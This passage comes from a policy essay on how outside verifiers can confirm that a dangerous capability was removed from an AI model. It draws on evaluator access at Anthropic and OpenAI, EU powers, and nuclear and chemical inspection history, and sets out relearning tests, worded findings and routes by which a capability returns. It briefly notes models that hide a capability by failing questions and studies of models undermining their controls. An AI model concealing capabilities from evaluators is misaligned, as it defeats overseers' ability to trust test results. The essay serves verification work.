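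FlashProve is a prototype, and Anthropic has released its code. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proofs take 70 to 95 times the resources of running the model normally. That is too much for proving everything a busy service produces, but it is practical for an inspection. At the higher figure, 300 proofs take about the same resources as 28,500 ordinary answers.

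The proof shows only which model answered, not what that model could relearn, so it can't replace a relearning test. The proof also covers only the service that inspectors can sample, so a developer could serve the altered model to every customer and keep the original for its own staff.

### What outsiders may do in late 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. If those tools include fine-tuning, METR could probably run a relearning test, but it would still need a suitable comparison model and enough computing time.

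Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing an adverse result, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that these categories include customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

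METR has already used its right to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's redactions for METR's other November report removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

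That led to a dispute with the British Parliament. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing material could help other developers move faster. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Under managed access, a host that withheld this much would have to offer some other way to settle the question, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary and doesn't give Parliament the right to one.

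A relearning test could cause the same problem, because the number of chip-hours a model needs to learn something is information about training. Publishing only the ratio *R* would reveal less, but the hours help verifiers detect a rigged comparison model. The parties should agree before the test that the developer cannot redact *R* and that a second verifier will see the hours in confidence.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors:

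- **Apollo Research** has six people there for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** is spending six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- **Goodfire** is analysing the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

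None of these assignments concerns a removed capability, so a relearning test would need a new agreement. Some of the access would help with such a test, since Apollo gets selected training checkpoints, training data, and the tools and computing power to run its own tests.

Apollo can also publish unfavourable findings. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits as essential.

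OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors.

The European Commission can inspect models without an invitation because, since 2 August 2026, it has had legal powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider that refuses access. The Act allows access through the ordinary programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover fine-tuning, although a company could contest that in court. The Commission could publish an adverse finding as long as it protected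 trade secrets, and it could restrict or recall the model. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might be unable to inspect an original version that the developer never released.

The fourth source of access is still mostly a promise. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary, and whether an auditor may fine-tune a model or publish a bad result will depend on the auditor's contract.

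Auditors also need a specific claim to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. A claim that a capability is gone is easier to standardise than most, because it can take a form such as "*R* is at least 0.9 on this test, against this comparison model", which an auditor can check within the margin of error.

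### Who should do the checking

| Verifier | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Complete | None | Highest |
| An outside assessor working by invitation | Deep, but the developer sets the terms | Moderate; the assessor may hope for another invitation | High, but few people |
| A government body | Backed by law, within its territory | Independent of the company, though perhaps not of national interests | Mixed, because of pay |
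| An international inspectorate | Whatever the treaty grants | Highest, if no state controls it | Hardest to recruit and keep |

Developers can test their own models seriously. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, which took skills and computing power that few outsiders had. But a developer that both chooses the test and profits from passing it can stop looking for dangerous capabilities too soon, even if everyone involved is honest.

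An outside assessor removes some of that pressure. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies. Critics still see possible conflicts of interest in these arrangements, point to the failures of financial auditing, and want stronger government regulation. Even an assessor that takes no money from a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it if it needs the company's permission to enter.

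A government body can inspect without an invitation, but it has to find people who can do the work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. Hiring fifty such engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year. Governments could easily afford that, but few could justify paying officials so much. The OPCW makes the problem worse by limiting most staff to seven years, which already forces experienced people to leave.

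Seconding staff from outside assessors to the government would help, because they have the skill to inspect and the government could give them the legal right of entry and the power to publish. These inspectors should have to wait before taking a job at a company they have inspected, because a salary offer from the company could influence their findings.

If several states are involved, a neutral inspectorate is easier to coordinate and harder to accuse of bias. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors carried out the inspections in 47% of the multilateral treaties they studied, while the two states inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral ones. An AI agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably begin with each side's experts inspecting the other's data centres. These experts would have the skill to run a relearning test, but they would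 also have the strongest reasons to steal the weights, and their countries are the two most likely to be able to break the protected hardware.

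## Stating a finding and watching for the capability's return

Governments, courts and customers may rely on a verifier's stated finding for years. Inspectorates have learned to word their findings narrowly.

### How inspectorates word their conclusions

In its May 2026 report on Syria, the OPCW confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed, but wrote that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". To confirm destruction, inspectors need a record for every declared plant, and finding one still standing would prove them wrong. They only have to point to gaps and contradictions to refuse to call a declaration complete, and the OPCW had been doing that for years before anyone found the hidden bombs.

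The IAEA also separates what a state declared from what it may have left out. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's conclusions on 137 states that had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. An honest state can therefore receive the weaker conclusion because its evaluation isn't finished. The EU calls these protocols "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material.

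The IAEA draws the broader conclusion when it finds no sign of diversion and no indication of undeclared material. An inspector who writes "no indication" claims that the search could have found one, but does not promise that nothing is there. In a work programme for Iraq dated 19 March 2003, the day before the invasion began, the IAEA (2003) reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. It added that inspections could not rule out small-scale work, such as computer simulations or laboratory work by a few scientists, and listed tasks that Iraq should complete within two to three months before the agency could give a full assurance.

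Inspectors can also withhold assurance and explain why. In June 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the open issues. UN News reports that these included man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, which Iran had not credibly explained. Grossi's statement reported the particles and the lack of a credible explanation without saying what Iran was doing at the time.

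UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) sorts about 100 unanswered questions into 29 groups and suggests what Iraq could do to resolve each group. According to the document, the Security Council had probably asked for precise tasks to protect Iraq from any "moving of the goalposts". An inspectorate that publishes such a list commits itself to closing an issue once the owner supplies the requested evidence.

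The drawback of calling an item "unresolved" is that readers may take it to mean "hidden". UNMOVIC's head, Blix (2003), tried to prevent this in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* when he discussed some 1,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for chemical agent. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, adding that nobody could exclude the possibility either.

| Finding | What its author must be able to show | What would prove the author wrong |
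|---|---|---|
| We verified the destruction of everything declared | A record of each item's identity and destruction | A declared item turns up intact |
| We cannot call the declaration complete | Specific gaps or contradictions | The gaps were the inspectors' own mistakes |
| We found no indication of anything undeclared | A search that could have found it | The inspectors overlooked an indication they already had |
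| These issues remain unresolved | A list, and the evidence that would close each issue | The owner had already supplied that evidence |
| Everything is in peaceful use | Both a checked declaration and a search beyond it | Anyone finds prohibited material that existed at the time |

A developer's statement that a model "is safe" fits none of these rows, because nobody can name the fact that would prove it false.

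### Clearing a cheat and condemning a party that complied

An inspectorate can make two opposite errors, and different people pay for them.

UNSCOM came close to clearing a state that was cheating. The United Nations' *Status of the Implementation of the Special Commission's Plan* (October 1994) described UNSCOM as "approaching a full understanding" of Iraq's past weapons programmes. Nine months later Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, and UNSCOM later had to revise favourable conclusions that had relied on Iraq's word. When inspectors clear a state that is cheating, the people within reach of its weapons bear most of the risk. Honest states are also harmed, because the next clearance is less credible.

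The opposite error is to condemn a party for weapons it no longer has. Kelley writes that Iraq's nuclear programme had been completely destroyed in the early 1990s and that inspectors thoroughly documented its absence in 2003. One lesson he draws is that others may refuse to accept that disarmament has succeeded. Iraq had broken some of its obligations by destroying weapons in secret and building banned missiles. But the invading governments accused it of holding stocks that it did not have, and ordinary Iraqis, who had not lied to inspectors, suffered for the mistake.

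An honest party may also be unable to produce the proof inspectors want. Conetta (2003), in *Disarming Iraq*, calls it a "fragile assumption" that Iraq could have supplied a complete and consistent account after a decade of war. He notes that the US Defense Department had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits in peacetime.

If a verifier wrongly clears an AI model, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company. If it wrongly refuses to clear one, the developer loses sales, customers lose a useful product, and other developers learn that removing a capability brings them no benefit. The verifier is likely to get far more blame for a missed capability than for an unnecessary refusal, so it has a reason to be too cautious. A regulator should therefore decide how to weigh the two errors before seeing the results.

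The weighing can be written as a threshold. Let *A* be the cost of clearing a model that still has the capability, and *B* the cost of refusing a model that has lost it. Clearing the model has the lower expected cost when:

probability that the capability remains < *B* / (*A* + *B*)

If a wrong clearance is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the regulator should clear the model only if the probability that it still has the capability is below 10%.

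### An invented case, from declaration to finding

Suppose a developer declares that version 4.2 of its model can no longer guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The developer supplies the hash of the weights, a definition of the capability, the original model's test scores, and logs of the removal and all later training. The parties start from a 30% probability that the capability is still in the model, based on how often similar removals have failed.

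The verifier makes three checks:

- **Questioning.** The model scores 27% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. The original scored 80%. Questioning would miss a hidden capability 80% of the time, because models easily learn to fail questions.
- **A relearning test.** The model needs 3,600 chip-hours of fine-tuning to reach a score of 75%. A comparison model that the verifier trained without the dangerous material needs 4,000. *R* is therefore 0.9, above the 0.8 that the parties agreed on beforehand. This test would miss a hidden capability 30% of the time.
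- **Records.** The verifier samples the logs and training files and finds no dangerous text and no undeclared training. This check would miss a hidden capability half the time.

Imagine 1,000 developers making the same claim, of whom 300 still have the capability in their models. If the checks are independent, questioning misses 240 of the 300, the relearning test misses 72 of those, and the records check misses 36 of those. The 700 honest developers also pass. About 5% of the developers that pass (36 of 736) still have the capability.

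But the checks may miss the same cases. If a model's knowledge is hidden so well that fine-tuning doesn't bring it out, questioning almost certainly won't either. A developer capable of building such a model could probably also produce clean logs. If questioning and records add nothing to the relearning test, 90 of the 300 pass along with the 700 honest developers, and the probability is 90/790, or about 11%.

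A careful verifier might sign this:

> This finding covers version 4.2 of the model, whose hash appears in annex A. We tested it between 2 and 27 November 2026 for the capability that annex B defines. We found no indication that the capability remains in these weights. We estimate the probability that it does at 5% to 11%, depending on how much our checks tend to miss the same things. Our starting estimate was 30%. Restoring the capability took 90% as much fine-tuning as teaching it to a model that had never seen the material. This cost about $9,000 in chip time, using training texts we already had. We did not look for undeclared copies or check whether the developer deleted the original version. This finding does not cover later versions, or version 4.2 with tools that annex C does not list. It expires on 27 November 2027, or earlier if any event in annex D occurs.

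The verifier writes "no indication" because the tests cannot show that the capability was destroyed. The hash prevents the developer from attaching the finding to another model. Including the starting estimate lets a more suspicious reader redo the arithmetic with their own, and someone who started at 50% would end at 11% to 23%.

A regulator with a 10% threshold can't sensibly clear or condemn the model yet, because it passes if the checks are independent and fails if they overlap, and more evidence is available. Baker and colleagues list ways to respond to an ambiguous result under an AI agreement. The verifier first asks for clarification and investigates the suspicious area more closely. It can then ask for more intrusive access, demand a temporary shutdown in extreme cases, or support a partial penalty. Partial penalties are meant to deter violators from splitting one large violation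 into several ambiguous ones.

In this case, private interviews with the engineers who altered the model might be enough. If interviews miss a hidden capability half the time, for reasons unrelated to the other checks, a clean result would lower the range to between 2.5% and 6%. The regulator could then clear the model under either assumption.

### Long-term monitoring in Iraq

Even a correct finding applies only to the time it was made. Blix told the Security Council that Iraq could still be disarmed quickly if it cooperated fully, but that the UN would keep monitoring it afterward until the Council decided otherwise.

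According to the United Nations' 1994 report, UNSCOM teams set up the system by visiting sites to decide which needed monitoring, and by listing and tagging equipment that had lawful uses but could also help make weapons. They planned monitoring for about 30 missile sites, 50 chemical sites and 75 biological sites. Iraq had to update its declarations every six months, and a centre in Baghdad was to have about 80 staff. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reports 30 cameras at seven suspected weapons plants, with sensors to detect tampering, and 23 air samplers at 15 chemical sites.

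This system could detect a change at a known site, such as a missing machine, a rearranged production line or an unexpected chemical in the air, but it could not watch equipment that nobody had listed. The 1994 report warned that errors in the original inventory would carry into the monitoring, and Iraq was still hiding its biological weapons programme at the time.

UNMOVIC credits monitoring with ending missile projects that Iraq had tried to conceal in 1992 and 1993. It found that Iraq resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), however, reports that Iraq continued some prohibited activities during the first four years despite monitoring, though much of that period came before the full system was running.

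When inspectors returned in late 2002, they found that some of the earlier destruction had not lasted. Iraq had rebuilt casting chambers for a banned missile after UNSCOM supervised their destruction. Blix reported that the chambers could again produce motors for missiles with ranges well over the 150-kilometre limit. Inspectors also tagged machines that UNSCOM had destroyed and Iraq had repaired, including some at a company that made oil, salt and detergents, according to UN News (2003). Under the cost standard for destruction, a machine was only damaged if repairing it costs much less than replacing it.

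Iraq itself had declared the rebuilt chambers and supplied the data from which experts concluded that its new Al Samoud 2 missile could exceed the limit. Requiring regular reports can therefore expose a violation even when the owner disputes it.

Monitoring lost much of its value soon after the inspectors left. UNMOVIC (2005) knew of about 7,900 pieces of equipment and batches of material that had been at 109 sites. Two years after the invasion of Iraq, it could not conclude what was still inside the undamaged buildings or where all the removed items had gone.

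Conetta argues that monitoring could have made up for doubts about whether Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. Even if Iraq had kept some, inspectors and surveillance aircraft would have made it harder to test them, train with them or rebuild a large programme. This argument is convincing for weapons that need factories and test ranges, but much less so for an AI model that someone can keep on a disk and run on one server.

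### Routine inspections of chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, ordinary chemical plants can also be inspected for weapons production. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the inspection thresholds depend on how dangerous and how widely used a chemical is. A plant can be inspected if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of a listed chemical with large commercial uses. For listed chemicals with limited commercial uses, the threshold is between 10 kilograms and 10 tonnes, and applies to processing and consumption as well as production.

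Plants that handle the limited-use chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice, and an inspection can last up to 96 hours. Inspectors tour the site and draw up a mass balance from three years of production, purchase, sales and waste records. They also check that the plant isn't making warfare agents, and occasionally take samples. Inspectors visit British plants of this kind every three or four years on average, so they are present for only about 0.3% of the time and have to rely on records for the rest.

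Inspectors on these visits can discover that a large quantity of a chemical is missing, or that a plant's reactors and safety equipment don't suit its declared products. They would probably miss a small laboratory, a secret plant, or a short production run between visits if the owner kept convincing false records.

The OPCW grades the problems it finds. Small errors, such as an outdated address, lead to a recommendation to correct the next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" covers more serious omissions, such as a plant that the owner should have declared. Inspectors may record an "uncertainty" if they can't complete the mass balance because records are missing, or if the owner doesn't give them enough access. An uncertainty doesn't mean that anyone has diverted chemicals, but according to the British guide, other states will take it as a sign of non-compliance. In Britain,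 a company can also be prosecuted just for failing to keep adequate records.

An AI inspectorate could use the same grades. A wrong version number would need only a correction, while missing fine-tuning logs would count as an uncertainty. But visits every few years would be far too rare, because a developer can change a model in an afternoon.

### How an AI capability can come back

Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, and so can customers if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. They may bring the capability back by accident, as Jin and colleagues did when they trained altered models on ordinary instructions. While the developer controls the weights, it can screen customers' training texts and test each new version before release. Once the developer publishes the weights, a verifier should assume that someone will try to restore the capability, and the useful part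 of the finding is how hard that would be.

A developer could also restore the capability through distillation, by training the altered model on answers from a model that still has it, if that model answers the relevant questions. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The dispute concerns commercial and national competition, and nobody in it has to show that a company was trying to restore a dangerous capability.

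Distillation can also get round a filter that looks for known dangerous documents, because the other model's answers are new text with new hashes. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood training on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Someone could collect that much text from 600,000 answers of 500 tokens each. The company that runs the other model might notice so many requests on one subject, unless they were spread over many accounts.

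A finding on version 4.2 provides little evidence about version 5, which may be trained on different data or started from a copy saved before the removal. Another company may also train a model with the same capability. The finding on version 4.2 would still be correct, but the removal would protect people much less.

New tools can make a model more dangerous without any change to its weights. A search engine can supply missing facts, and laboratory software can check a proposed procedure. Several copies working together may finish a task that one copy would not. Better software around a model might also fix general failings like those that limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests. A verifier who monitors only the hash would miss these changes, so the finding has to list the tools the testers used.

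| Route back | Do the tested weights change? | Best warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | A new hash or a fine-tuning log; none after publication |
| Distillation | Yes | Unusual requests to the other model; training records |
| New training run | A new model appears | Chip-time accounts for large runs; tests before release |
| New tools | No | A register of tools; repeated tests of the whole system |

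### When a finding should expire

Falling training costs make all of these routes easier except adding new tools. *R* may not change, since cheaper chips and better training methods can reduce both costs in the ratio by the same proportion. A model could keep an *R* of 0.9 while the price of restoring the capability fell from $9,000 to $900.

The parties can estimate how long a finding will remain useful by agreeing on the lowest restoration cost that they would still find reassuring. If costs halve at a steady rate:

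useful life = halving time × log₂(cost today / lowest acceptable cost)

Suppose restoring the capability in version 4.2 would cost an outsider $400,000, almost all of it for specialists to write the training texts, and the parties want the cost to stay above $100,000. Two halvings would bring it down to that level, so the finding is useful for two years if costs halve every year, but for only one if they halve every six months. The parties don't know the true rate, so they should plan for the faster one and have the finding expire after 12 months, as in the example.

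Costs can also fall suddenly. If someone releases a model that can write the specialist texts, the price could drop from $400,000 to little more than the $9,000 in chip time. An expiry date can't anticipate this, so the finding also needs a list of events that require a new test:

- The developer changes the weights in any way, including by compressing them.
- The developer gives the model a new kind of tool, or much more time and computing power for each task.
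- Researchers find a better way to recover capabilities from models altered by the same method.
- Someone publishes suitable training texts or a model that can produce them.
- The weights leak, or an undeclared copy turns up.
- The developer loses the relevant logs or refuses the access that it agreed to.

The extent of retesting can depend on what prompted it. After compression, the verifier could repeat the questions and a short relearning test. If researchers publish a better recovery method, the verifier should try it on the exact weights it tested before, so someone has to keep a copy of them. A leak doesn't change what the model can do, but the developer can no longer block access, so the verifier should update the estimate of the resources an outsider would need to restore the capability.

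The developer will learn about most changes to its own model first, so it should have to report them within a fixed period, such as 14 days. The verifier can watch for new research and rival models. If the developer fails to report a change, the finding should lapse from the date of the change, even if the verifier discovers it months later. Otherwise, the developer would benefit from not reporting it.
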